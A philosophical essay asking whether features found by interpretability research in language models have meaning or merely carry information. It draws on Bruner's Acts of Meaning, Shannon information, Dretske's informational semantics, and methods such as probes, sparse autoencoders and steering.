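# Do a language model's internal features have meaning, or do they only carry information? Bruner's distinction and the claims of interpretability research

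## Features, information and meaning: the terms of the question

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behavior depends on billions of internal numbers that are set by training on huge quantities of text, not written by programmers, and it is hard to tell what these numbers do by inspecting them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. Researchers in this field often describe their findings in terms of meaning, saying that one part of a model "represents" a bridge and another a language or a plan.

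To say that a language model contains a representation of fear is to say that some pattern in the numbers it computes stands for fear. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reported such representations for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. What would make such a claim true? Perhaps it is enough that the pattern appears when the text is frightening and is mostly absent otherwise. Perhaps the rest of the model must also use the pattern. Or perhaps neither fact makes the pattern *about* fear, just as a rash can come and go with measles without being about measles. This worry is older than language models. In *Acts of Meaning* (1990), the psychologist Jerome Bruner complained that psychology had given up the study of meaning for the study of information processing.

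Whether the model feels anything is a separate question. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply subjective experience, and something can stand for fear without having such experience, as the printed word "fear" does.

### What researchers find inside a model

Claude and its competitors are transformers, which split text into words or fragments of words and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each position in the text. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running total as a shared communication channel. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the list. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of increases and decreases in those numbers.

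A *feature* is a pattern of activity in this space, usually a direction, that researchers treat as one unit. Researchers moved from single neurons to directions because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, though Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis. To find directions for emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion word. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies. The pattern left for "afraid" supposedly stands for fear.

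That method needs a list of emotions to begin with, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Training penalizes both the gap between the activation and its reconstruction and the total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given piece of text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) puts the largest set in Anthropic's 2024 study of an earlier Claude model at about 34 million features. The reconstruction is inexact, and the error can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced activations with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with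 a tenth of the computing power.

To build a *probe*, a researcher picks a property in advance, labels some examples, and trains a small classifier to predict the property from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the property can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not recover it itself. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a powerful enough probe may be finding patterns in noise. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does.

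An *intervention* goes further by changing an internal state on purpose and observing the effect. In a simple example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "the capital of Italy is", copies some of its activations, and pastes them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the pasted activations matter for that difference. This doesn't test what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. In another technique, called steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Sofroniew and colleagues did this while Claude chose between pairs of activities, and scored each activity on an Elo scale, the rating system used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction on the words for an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.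 Interpretability researchers say "represents" with some confidence because of results like these.

### Shannon information, natural information and semantic content

Part of the trouble is that everyone agrees activations carry "information", and the word covers at least two things that fall short of meaning.

*Shannon information* is the reduction of uncertainty, measured in bits. The mathematician Claude Shannon developed it in the 1940s for communications engineering. The uncertainty of a source is its entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and *p* is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and learning how it landed yields one bit, whatever the toss decides. Shannon left such differences out deliberately. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, a survey of research on synthetic cells, observes that his measure was not designed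 to capture what messages mean. Even so, cognitive science's present understanding of information derives from Shannon's theory, according to *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty*.

*Natural information* is what one state of affairs reliably indicates about another, as smoke indicates fire and tree rings indicate age. It has a subject matter, since smoke is a sign of fire in particular, but the sign itself cannot be wrong. If a stage machine fills a theater with smoke and someone in the audience concludes that the building is on fire, the error lies in that person's inference rather than in the smoke.

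*Semantic content* is what a state is about, in the sense that lets the state be correct or mistaken. A map that shows a bridge where there is only river is wrong about the river. Chalmers (2025) has this in mind in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* when he defines representations as internal entities that stand for other entities. He contrasts this definition with the common habit in AI of calling any internal pattern of activity a representation. His standard is fairly low, since he thinks a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees.

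### An invented unit

A hypothetical example shows how much information and meaning differ. A researcher has 1,000 passages of text, 100 of them about ferries. A unit inside a model fires on 90 percent of the ferry passages and on 5 percent of the rest.

| | Unit fires | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About ferries | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not about ferries | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

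*Mutual information* is the standard measure of how strongly the unit and the topic are related. It is the uncertainty about the topic minus the average uncertainty that remains once the researcher knows the unit's activity. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often use it to estimate how strongly a model encodes a property.

Before the researcher looks at the unit, the chance that the passage is about ferries is 10 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. If the unit is silent, the chance drops to 10 in 865, or about 1 percent, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.091 bits. If it fires, the chance rises to 90 in 135, or two thirds, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.918 bits. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.865 × 0.091 + 0.135 × 0.918, or about 0.203 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.469 − 0.203, or roughly 0.27 bits.

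When the unit fires, the researcher becomes *more* uncertain, because a near-certain "no" turns into an open question. The 0.27 bits come from the many times the unit does not fire. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review of attempts to join the two subjects, remarks that information theory deals with whole ensembles of messages, while the study of cognition deals with a particular message. The 0.27 bits figure describes the ensemble, so it does not show whether the unit was right about a particular passage.

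Changing the label "ferries" in the table to "inheritance tax" would not change the four counts or the 0.27, because the formula uses only the probabilities. Similarly, if the passages about ferries in this collection were exactly the passages about timetables, the unit would share 0.27 bits with each topic, and the figure would give no reason to favor one over the other. A unit that fires exactly when this one is silent would also have the same score.

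Mutual information is also symmetric. If we start with the unit instead of the topic, its firing has an entropy of 0.571 bits, which falls to 0.305 once the topic is known, and the difference is again 0.27. The two differences are always equal, because an equivalent formula, which Barez and colleagues also give, compares how often the two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent, and swapping them changes neither quantity. Aboutness is not symmetric in this way, since a portrait is about its sitter without the sitter being about the portrait. Likewise, if the unit is about ferries, it hardly follows that ferries, or passages on ferries, are about the unit.

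The remaining 45 firings, one in three, were on other topics. In Shannon's terms they are noise, and they are one of the reasons the figure is 0.27 rather than the full 0.469. In terms of natural information, they make the unit a middling indicator, since two in three of its firings are on passages about ferries. Calling them *mistakes* makes the stronger claim that the unit means ferries and fired incorrectly. But if all 45 passages turn out to concern canal boats and harbor tugs, someone could reply that the unit means boats of several sorts and has not misfired once. Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem.

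### Vehicle and content

The field's vocabulary makes the question easy to miss. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for two different things. Sometimes it is a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. Sometimes it is a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind have long distinguished the *vehicle*, the internal state that does the representing, from the *content*, which is what it represents. People don't confuse the word "ferry" with the boat, but "the ferry feature" could mean either the direction in activation space or the boats.

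Recent papers support this complaint. Ronge and colleagues use "feature" for a unit in a sparse autoencoder, which is a vehicle. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, which is a content, and calls the corresponding direction a "feature vector". Researchers who use the word for a vehicle also disagree about which kind, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the candidates. Sharkey and colleagues concede that a satisfying formal definition is elusive. Some researchers now call an autoencoder's units "latents" to avoid the word "feature".

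The two senses of "feature" support different conclusions. Suppose a team reports that it has found the ferry feature. If "feature" refers to a vehicle, the team is claiming that the model contains a direction with certain causes and effects, which experiments can establish. If it refers to content, the team is claiming that the model represents ferries. A reader who accepts the first claim but remembers it as the second has adopted a theory of meaning without noticing. The simplest way to avoid this is to use "feature" only for the vehicle and ask separately what, if anything, a given feature is about.

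Williams and colleagues think the separation is useful in practice because it splits one vague research program into two clear ones. The first is about which contents models learn to represent, such as facts about causes in the world or only the ways in which words tend to occur together. The second is about which internal structures do the representing, and how vehicles for single objects or properties combine into vehicles for whole facts. Neither program can make much progress without a theory of content, which explains what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or merely cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues mention that such a theory might be based on the inputs that activate the state, the behavior it leads to, the examples the model was trained on, or the state's relations to other states. These options can lead to different conclusions about the same feature.

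### Could the state be wrong?

The test that separates semantic content from anything weaker is whether the state can be wrong. A state that merely correlates with some condition may do so weakly, but a weak correlation is not an error. A state can misrepresent only if some standard, independent of what actually triggers it, determines what it should respond to.

Suppose Chalmers's thermostat is mounted directly above a lamp, so that it reads 70 in a room at 60. The reading is wrong if it represents the temperature of the room, right if it represents the temperature of the thermostat's own sensor, and neither if the thermostat represents nothing and simply responds to heat. The physics is the same in all three cases, but they differ in what standard, if any, the reading has to meet.

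Two kinds of error are easy to mistake for this one. A researcher can mislabel a feature, writing "ferries" on a unit that has nothing to do with them, in which case the error is the researcher's. Or the researcher can stipulate that the unit means ferries and count the 45 stray firings as errors. This gives the unit *derived content*, the kind a mark on a map has because somebody assigned it. The stipulation creates a standard for judging the firings, but that standard depends on the researcher. The claim that a model itself represents ferries requires a standard that holds whether or not anyone has stipulated what the unit means.

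A bare concept is neither true nor false. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We therefore need to know what proposition a feature's firing represents before we can ask whether the feature is wrong. For the invented unit it might be "this passage is about ferries", but for the fear direction it is less obvious. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who reports a break-in and a dying phone, and measured the emotion directions just before the reply. If the user had invented the story, it is unclear whether a strong "afraid" reading would be a mistake about the user or an accurate response to frightening text. Sofroniew and colleagues say the directions track whichever emotion matters for processing the present context and predicting the text that follows,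 rather than persistently tracking the emotional state of any one person or character.

The field's working definitions do not settle whether features have meaning or only carry information. For Barez and colleagues, a feature associated with a concept is a structure whose activation predicts the presence or expression of the concept and is causally relevant to it. Ronge and colleagues start from a two-part criterion from the philosopher Freiesleben, which requires that a part of the model activate when instances of the concept appear in the input, and that manipulating this part change the concept's role in the model's prediction. Both definitions combine prediction with control and are sensible guides for experiment, but neither includes a condition under which the state would be in error. If steering with the invented unit made a model write about ferries, the unit could reasonably count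 as a ferry feature on either definition, and its 45 stray firings would count only as imperfect correlation.

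## Bruner's argument that psychology gave up meaning for information

Jerome Bruner thought psychologists had too much reverence for prediction, causal explanation and reductionism. In the preface to *Acts of Meaning* he asks why understanding something should always require predicting what we will observe. He also prefers a plausible interpretation to a causal explanation that researchers can get only by making their subject artificial. Interpretability's working definitions of a feature rest on prediction and control, which is roughly the kind of evidence he thought insufficient for studying meaning. But he was writing about human beings, in 1990, so applying his argument to the inside of a language model goes beyond what he claimed there.

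Bruner (1915–2016) helped found the kind of psychology he later attacked. When he started out, most American experimental psychologists were behaviorists, who studied the links between stimuli and responses and regarded thoughts, memories and goals as unscientific. In 1947 he and Cecile Goodman had rich and poor children judge the size of coins. The poor children overestimated the size more, as if a coin's value to them affected how big it looked. Harvard University's *Jerome Bruner*, a short biography, credits him with helping to end behaviorism's dominance through this kind of work and *A Study of Thinking* (1956), on how people form concepts. In 1960 he and the psychologist George Miller founded Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies. *Acts of Meaning* grew out of lectures he gave in Jerusalem in December 1989.

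### What the cognitive revolution was for

American psychology began studying the mind again in the 1950s and 1960s, a change usually called the "cognitive revolution." Bruner says he and his friends intended it as an "all-out effort to establish meaning as the central concept of psychology." They wanted to describe the meanings people create from their encounters with the world, and then work out how people create them.

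They expected to need help from other disciplines. The Center's advisory committee included the philosopher W. V. Quine, the historian of ideas H. Stuart Hughes, and the linguist Roman Jakobson. Bruner also recalls that the law professor Paul Freund came to its colloquia because the Center seemed interested in how rules affect what people do, which jurisprudence also studies. Freund had in mind rules like those of grammar, as opposed to scientific laws. People can break such rules, unlike the laws of physics, so studying how people follow them means studying things that can be done wrongly.

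Bruner says that psychologists then began, "very early on", to move from the construction of meaning to the processing of information. Historians and other participants describe this period differently. Baars (1986), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology*, describes a change between 1955 and 1965 that nobody announced until long afterwards. Many experimental psychologists broke the behaviorists' prohibitions reluctantly, and often by euphemism. They wrote about "memory" before they dared to write about "mental representation", and about "semantic features" before "the organization of meaning". If so, the technical vocabulary came before open talk of meaning, which is close to the reverse of Bruner's story.

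Baars also gives computers a more helpful role. Edward Tolman, an earlier psychologist, had written about purposes and "cognitive maps", which his colleagues thought unscientific. A few decades later these ideas had become respectable, partly because the theory of computation had shown that a physical device could have something like goals and representations. Baars doesn't think most psychologists accepted the full computational picture at the time, and he says that experiments changed their minds. This too fits poorly with Bruner's claim that computation became the ruling metaphor almost at once.

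Several others put information at the beginning of the revolution. Pinker, in *The Cognitive Revolution*, a short account of Harvard's part in it, says that Bruner and three other Harvard scholars launched it using new ideas about computation, feedback, information and communication. In 1977, Philip Johnson-Laird and Peter Wason summed it up as the overthrow of behaviorism by information processing. Gaines (1991), in *Between neuron, culture and logic*, sets their remark beside Bruner's as the opposing view. In 2003, Miller dated the conception of cognitive science to a day in September 1956, at a symposium on information theory. George Mandler, in *Origins of the Cognitive (R)evolution* (2002), questions whether there was a revolution. He thinks American psychologists slowly went back to interests that their colleagues abroad had never given up. Margaret Boden's history *Mind as Machine*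 (2006) traces the computational approach to the early 1940s, but it also gives Bruner some support by devoting a chapter to anthropology as the discipline that went missing from cognitive science.

Bruner really did hold the early aims he later described. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering Jerome Bruner*, a collection of tributes, the psycholinguist Dan Slobin quotes a 1962 book by Bruner that already describes people's representations of the world as shaped by "living in a society with a language, myths, a history". Slobin, a student at the Center in its first years, also remembers a seminar working through a draft translation of Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist who gave language and social life a central place in the development of thought. Bruner probably remembered his own program accurately but mistook it for the whole movement's.

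His philosophical argument survives this. Information could be indifferent to meaning even if psychologists had studied information from the first day.

### The argument on pages 3 and 4

Bruner first argues that psychologists changed their standard for a good theory. Once they had adopted the computer as their main metaphor for the mind, they began to require that a theory be computable, meaning that someone could in principle write it as a program. Bruner says this standard favored questions like how best to give control information to an operator who has to keep a vehicle in a set orbit. It didn't suit questions like how the idea of the self differs between Homeric Greece and the postindustrial world.

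Bruner describes information in a computer as a "precoded" message, meaning that someone has settled what it means before the computation starts. Suppose a hospital stores each patient's blood group as a two-digit number, with 01 for group O. The computer can count the 01s, sort them and compare them with last year's. None of these operations gives 01 its meaning, and all of them would run the same way if 01 stood for a type of diet instead. Bruner therefore says that meaning is neither an outcome of computation nor relevant to it, except "in the arbitrary sense of assignment."

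Bruner has a conventional machine in mind. A control unit stores messages at addresses in memory and fetches them, or holds them temporarily in a buffer, and the system then lists, orders, combines and compares them. Bruner writes that this system is "blind" to whether it is storing words from Shakespeare's sonnets or numbers from a random number table.

Bruner then turns to information theory, in which a message is informative if it reduces the number of alternatives, so somebody must have fixed the alternatives beforehand. He argues that a system working this way can deal with meaning only by looking up the entry stored under a code, as in a dictionary. He grants that it can also do a few things that look a little like handling meaning, such as solving anagrams or playing Scrabble, by rearranging letters and checking each result against a list. But he says it cannot handle vagueness, words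 with several senses, or metaphor. When it seems to, he compares it to a monkey in the British Museum, reaching the answer by brute force or a risky rule of thumb.

A few pages later he accuses psychologists of quietly readmitting behaviorism. In a passage that Nakai (2019) quotes in a review of the book, Bruner says old-fashioned learning theorists could join the revolution just by renaming their concepts. Stimulus and response became input and output, and reinforcement became feedback about the result of an operation. For these psychologists, he writes, "so long as there was a computable program, there was 'mind.'"

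Bruner's argument includes the claims that information does not depend on meaning and that a computer's symbols mean only what somebody outside the computer has assigned to them. The rest of the book defends a third claim, that people make meaning within a culture, through stories, everyday psychology and negotiation with one another. One can accept any one of the three and reject the others.

### The claim that information is indifferent to meaning

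If "information" means Shannon information, Bruner is right, for the reason that the invented ferry unit illustrated.

Bruner's view had evidence from the work of his colleague Miller. As Pinker recounts, Miller noticed that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, whether the items are digits, words or phrases. A random digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Seven digits therefore carry about 23 bits and seven words about 70, yet people find them about equally hard to hold. If memory had a fixed capacity in bits, the words should be three times as hard. Miller concluded that the limit applies to "chunks", and that what counts as one chunk depends on what the person already knows and can group together. A founder of information-processing psychology thus found that Shannon's measure missed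 something about the mind that has a good deal to do with meaning.

However, Bruner extends a point about Shannon's measure, which describes a source of messages, to computers in general. A program operates on particular messages, and what it does can depend on which messages they are. A program that copies files treats sonnets and random digits alike, as Bruner says, but a program that compresses files does not. It cannot get random digits below 3.3 bits each, on average, because no digit gives any clue to the next. English text would need log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits, per character if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent. Ordinary compression programs need only two or three, because in English the letters so far narrow down what can follow.

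Bruner could reply that the program still doesn't detect that it is compressing poetry, and he would be right, since it would compress gibberish with the same letter patterns just as well. His example fails, but the reply supports a better point, that a system can respond to the statistical structure of a text without responding to its meaning. It's less clear how much structure a system can respond to before "blind" stops being a fair description. Responding to letter patterns alone seems too little. But grammar is also structure, and so is the fact that a character who dies early in a novel rarely speaks later. Bruner doesn't have to settle this question, because the machine he describes responds to none of these patterns.

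### The claim that a computer's symbols mean only what someone has assigned to them

Defenders of the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a kind of computation, answered the claim that meaning is irrelevant to computation. Jerry Fodor, its best-known philosophical defender, agreed with Bruner that a computer responds only to the form of its symbols, or their *syntax*, but thought this was enough to keep its operations consistent with what the symbols mean. For example, a machine can apply the rule that "B" follows from "if A then B" and "A" by matching shapes, with no access to what A and B stand for. Whenever the premises are true, the conclusion will be true as well. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor compared the syntax of a symbol to the shape of a key, which determines what locks the key will open. John Haugeland summarized the idea as "take care of the syntax,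 and the semantics will take care of itself" in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985).

This is a good reply to part of Bruner's argument. A designer can arrange the machine so that its steps fit what the symbols mean, even though the meanings do not cause the steps, and that fit is the reason for building the machine. The reply also implies that assigning meanings to symbols is less arbitrary than Bruner suggests. If someone reads a payroll program as a record of chess games, most of its steps will make no sense.

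Even so, syntax does not determine a single interpretation. For example, an electronic gate with two inputs might give a high output only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading with high = true | Reading with high = false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true and true gives true | false or false gives false |
| high | low | low | true and false gives false | false or true gives true |
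| low | high | low | false and true gives false | true or false gives true |
| low | low | low | false and false gives false | true or true gives true |

The same gate computes *and* if high voltage means "true" and *or* if high voltage means "false". Both readings fit every step of the gate's operation, so no further measurement of it will favor one of them. An engineer chooses between them and records the choice in the manual. Bruner's word "assignment" seems right for this case, although the engineer has far fewer assignments to choose from than the hospital clerk had.

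Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, tried to explain what symbols mean by how a system interacts with its surroundings. They held that a "physical symbol system" has what is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. *Connectionist explanation*, an essay on neural networks, lists the parts of such a system as a memory, a set of operators, control, input and output, and places it in an environment of objects and their relations. In their 1976 lecture on the idea, Newell and Simon said that an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. If a robot can use the symbol K7 to find a particular kettle and switch it on, K7 designates that kettle, regardless of how the programmer's notes define the symbol.

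Pinker similarly argued in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that symbols in the brain stand for things partly because those things trigger them through the senses, and partly because of the effects the symbols then have. He concluded that the computational theory lets meaning help cause behavior without any mystery about how. Pinker thinks computation showed how a mechanism could have meaning, which is almost the opposite of Bruner's complaint that psychologists had given up meaning for mechanism.

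Both answers locate the source of meaning in the system's causal connections with the world rather than in the programmer. This is promising, but it described few working programs in 1976. Programmers chose the symbols and typed in much of what the symbolic programs of the period dealt with, and Bruner's description was fair for such programs. Both answers also leave the disjunction problem unsolved. If the robot sometimes switches on the coffee machine instead, we cannot tell from Newell and Simon's definition whether it has made a mistake or whether K7 designates both appliances.

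The philosopher John Searle argued in 1984 that a program has form but no content. Gaines doubts that philosophical debate of this sort addresses Bruner's main concern, and thinks Searle's point captures only a small part of Bruner's complaint, which also concerned culture.

### The claim that human beings make meaning in a culture

Bruner's own theory starts from *folk psychology*, the everyday ideas about why people do what they do. These ideas explain action by beliefs, desires, intentions and commitments. He complains that most scientific psychologists dismissed such explanations in order to explain action from outside anyone's point of view. People learn a folk psychology from the culture they grow up in, and it gives them a sense of what is normal and therefore of what needs explaining.

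In Bruner's account, people use stories to explain departures from what is customary. Nakai lists four things that Bruner finds in narrative: agents acting toward goals, events in a definite order, a sensitivity to what is customary and what departs from it, and something close to a narrator's perspective. The sensitivity to custom matters most in his theory. The book describes an experiment in which the psychologist Joan Lucariello told young children about a birthday party. In some versions the party went as usual, and in others the birthday girl was unhappy, or poured water on the candles instead of blowing them out. The children told far more stories in response to the strange versions, and came up with their own reasons for what had happened. One suggested that the girl had forgotten what day it was and didn't have the right dress. The children evidently knew what a birthday party should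 be like, and used stories to make sense of behavior that didn't fit.

People also settle disagreements in this way. Suppose a man walks out of a wedding during the vows. Some guests take it as an insult, until his sister explains that he is a surgeon on call. The guests now agree that he left to treat a patient, though his movements are the same under either interpretation. Bruner thinks meaning depends on such "felicity conditions", the mitigating circumstances that people invoke to resolve their different interpretations. He calls this way of negotiating meaning "one of the crowning achievements of human development".

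This theory explains what the computational replies leave out. Neither Fodor's keys nor Newell and Simon's kettle would help the wedding guests tell whether they had seen an insult. The theory also contains a public standard of error, which doesn't depend on what caused a reading. The guests who saw an insult were mistaken, and they can find this out because other people can challenge their reading and offer facts against it.

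Bruner's account has a problem if we take it as a theory of all meaning. In the book he describes the realities people construct as social ones, negotiated with others and "distributed between them", neither inside the head nor simply out in the world. This seems to imply that no state of one brain has meaning by itself. But his earlier work suggests a more modest view. Harvard University describes his theory that children represent things through action, images and symbols, and only the symbolic kind depends on language. A toddler who reaches behind a cushion for a hidden toy seems to have some representation of where the toy is, and can be wrong about it, without having a story about it. The same seems true of a dog waiting at the wrong door.

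A defender of Bruner could reply that the toddler and the dog have representations, but that Bruner meant something else by "meaning." I think this is the most sensible way to read him.

On that reading, Bruner and the computationalists are mostly explaining different things. The computationalists want to know how a state inside a system can be about something, such as a kettle, while Bruner wants to know how people make sense of events such as a wedding. His theory could be entirely right, and internal states could still have semantic content. The things that carry meaning can also be meaningful even though meaning is social. The printed word "fear" means fear, although it does so only because of how English speakers use it.

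### Networks that learn their own codes

Bruner's passage describes a machine with addresses, a control unit and precoded messages. It doesn't mention neural networks, although they were already a serious alternative. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes on "connectionist" models, in which many simple units pass activity to one another along weighted connections. Marcus (2001) recalls in *The Algebraic Mind* that these volumes argued that the mind was much less like a computer than he had supposed.

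A network can represent things through its connections and still depend on a programmer to decide what its units stand for. Downes (2009), in *TNP 5. Distributed Representation*, written in 1990, discusses a well-known small network that stores facts about the members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. He points out that a unit represents a particular person because of its connections to other units, not because of any property of its own. This is quite different from a code stored at an address. But McClelland had put the connections in by hand, so he had still decided in advance which unit would stand for whom.

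Bruner's term "preassigned" is wrong for the features that interpretability researchers study, because those features form during training. Nobody at Anthropic set aside a direction in Claude's activation space for fear, so Sofroniew and colleagues had to look for one in the finished model. A transformer's input does use preassigned codes. A separate program first replaces each fragment of text with a number from a fixed list, and these numbers are as arbitrary as the hospital's code for blood groups. But training shapes what the model computes from them.

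Bruner's remark about blindness also needs revising. He was right about the individual operations, since a language model applies the same kinds of arithmetic to a sonnet and to a table of random numbers. But the model produces very different activations and predictions for the two. Using the same operations does not make the whole system blind, just as having the same nerve-cell chemistry for a sonnet and a phone book does not make a reader blind to poetry. Language models also routinely handle vague requests, ambiguous words and metaphors. Bruner thought an information-processing system could not do this because he assumed it had only precise, precoded entries to work with, but a trained network's activations for a word change with the words around it.

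Bruner's point about Shannon information applies better to language models. Training reduces a model's prediction error, and the usual measure of that error comes from information theory, so it takes no account of what the text is about. But this settles little about whether the states that training produces have meaning, because a process that takes no account of meaning can still produce something that has it, as natural selection presumably did with us.

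Bruner's account of culture applies oddly to language models. The text they learn from is full of folk psychology, and Sofroniew and colleagues derived their emotion directions from stories. But averaging over many stories tends to remove the details of each plot, such as who was afraid, what had gone wrong and who was telling the story. Bruner thought people made meaning out of these details. A direction for "afraid" might still be about fear in the way a word is, but it would be at most an ingredient of what he called meaning.

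Trained networks challenge Bruner's claim about assignment more than his other claims. The claim contains two ideas. Bruner says that somebody fixes the meanings of a computer's symbols before it runs, which is false of learned features. He also assumes that the symbols have no other source of meaning, and learning does not refute that. A researcher who labels a direction "afraid" could be assigning a meaning after training, much as the hospital clerk assigned one before the computer ran. To show otherwise, we would need to say what gives the direction its content apart from the label. It isn't enough that no programmer put the direction there, because the same is true of the rings in a tree, which carry only natural information.

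## The view that carrying information is enough for content

A tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anyone counts them. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought a theory of meaning should start from facts like this, and in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) he tried to explain the contents of thoughts in terms of this natural information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) complained that cognitive scientists commonly treat information as something minds impose on otherwise meaningless events. This assumes the ability to interpret things, which he wanted to explain. In his view, information existed before minds did and was "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured."

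If carrying information is enough for content, a feature in a language model could get its content from what it depends on, without a programmer or researcher assigning it. Researchers could also find out what that content is by measuring what the feature depends on.

### What information a signal carries

Dretske agreed that Shannon's measure, being an average, leaves out what any particular message is about. Still, engineers also need to know how far conditions at one end of a channel depend on conditions at the other, and Dretske took his definition from there. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

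P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. The *k* matters because someone who knows that the keys are in either the coat or the bag learns where they are by finding the coat empty, and someone who doesn't know this learns only that the coat is empty.

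Dretske thought any threshold short of certainty had absurd results, though one of 90 percent would be easier to meet. Suppose a signal makes it 91 percent likely that a passage is about ferries and 91 percent likely that it is in French. The chance that it is both could be as low as 82 percent, so with a 90 percent threshold the signal would carry each piece of information without carrying the two together. A lower threshold would also break what Dretske calls the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A chain of ten links, each 91 percent reliable, might get a message through only 39 percent of the time. Dretske also wanted to keep information close to knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know, before looking, that it is red, even though the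 chance is 94 percent.

One objection is that nothing is ever certain, since even a good voltmeter might have a weak spring. Dretske replies that we can't calculate any of these probabilities without holding some conditions fixed, and that engineers who call a meter reliable assume its spring is sound. He admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic, which makes information a little less independent of observers than he first suggests.

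The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms happen to have the same temperature, because it would have read the same if the other room had been colder. This requirement helps with a case that mutual information could not decide, in which the ferry passages in a collection are also exactly the passages about timetables. On Dretske's account, the researcher should test the unit on passages from outside the collection, including ferry passages without timetables and some bus timetables. If the unit fires on the ferry passages but not on the bus timetables, it carries information about ferries, and its match with timetables in the collection was a coincidence. Information in this sense can be about one thing without being about another that always accompanies it, and Dretske saw this as a trace of the aboutness that thoughts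 have.

### How learning was supposed to make error possible

Dretske never claimed that carrying information was enough to make a state a belief, because beliefs can be false and information as he defines it, like natural information in general, cannot. Voltmeters, for example, carry information but have no beliefs.

Dretske thought recognition required discarding information. A photograph of an apple carries the information that the object is an apple, along with information about its color, its size and the bowl it is in. To recognize apples, a system has to discard the rest, so that many different views produce the same type of internal state. Dretske called this *digitalization*, and said that a computer that only passed along what it received would not be recognizing anything.

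Dretske's explanation of error starts from maps. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry the information that there is water, and it still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. Nobody assigns such a role to a state of the brain, but he thought the state could acquire one through learning. A child sees birds and other things, and gets corrected, until a state in the child's brain responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If the child then sees an airplane and says "bird," a state of the same type has occurred. It is false because that type of state developed to carry the information that something is a bird, and this time the information is missing.

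Learning can also narrow the content. Everything a child learns to call "water" contains oxygen, so every sample carries the information that oxygen is present. But rust also contains oxygen, and the child won't call it "water", so the child hasn't acquired the concept of oxygen.

This is the strongest version of the informational view. It uses a relation that exists in nature and a familiar kind of learning to explain how a state can be mistaken. Features in language models seem to fit it well. They form during training, respond in one way to many different texts, and sometimes fire when it seems they shouldn't.

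### What probes find

Researchers who use probes require much less than Dretske did. When the invented ferry unit fires, the probability that the passage is about ferries is only two thirds, and few real features would do better. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so by that definition the firing does not carry the information that the passage is about ferries. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes thought this requirement was a mistake, though not one that ruined the general plan. Interpretability researchers have in effect sided with Suppes, since they count accuracy well above chance as evidence that a model encodes something.

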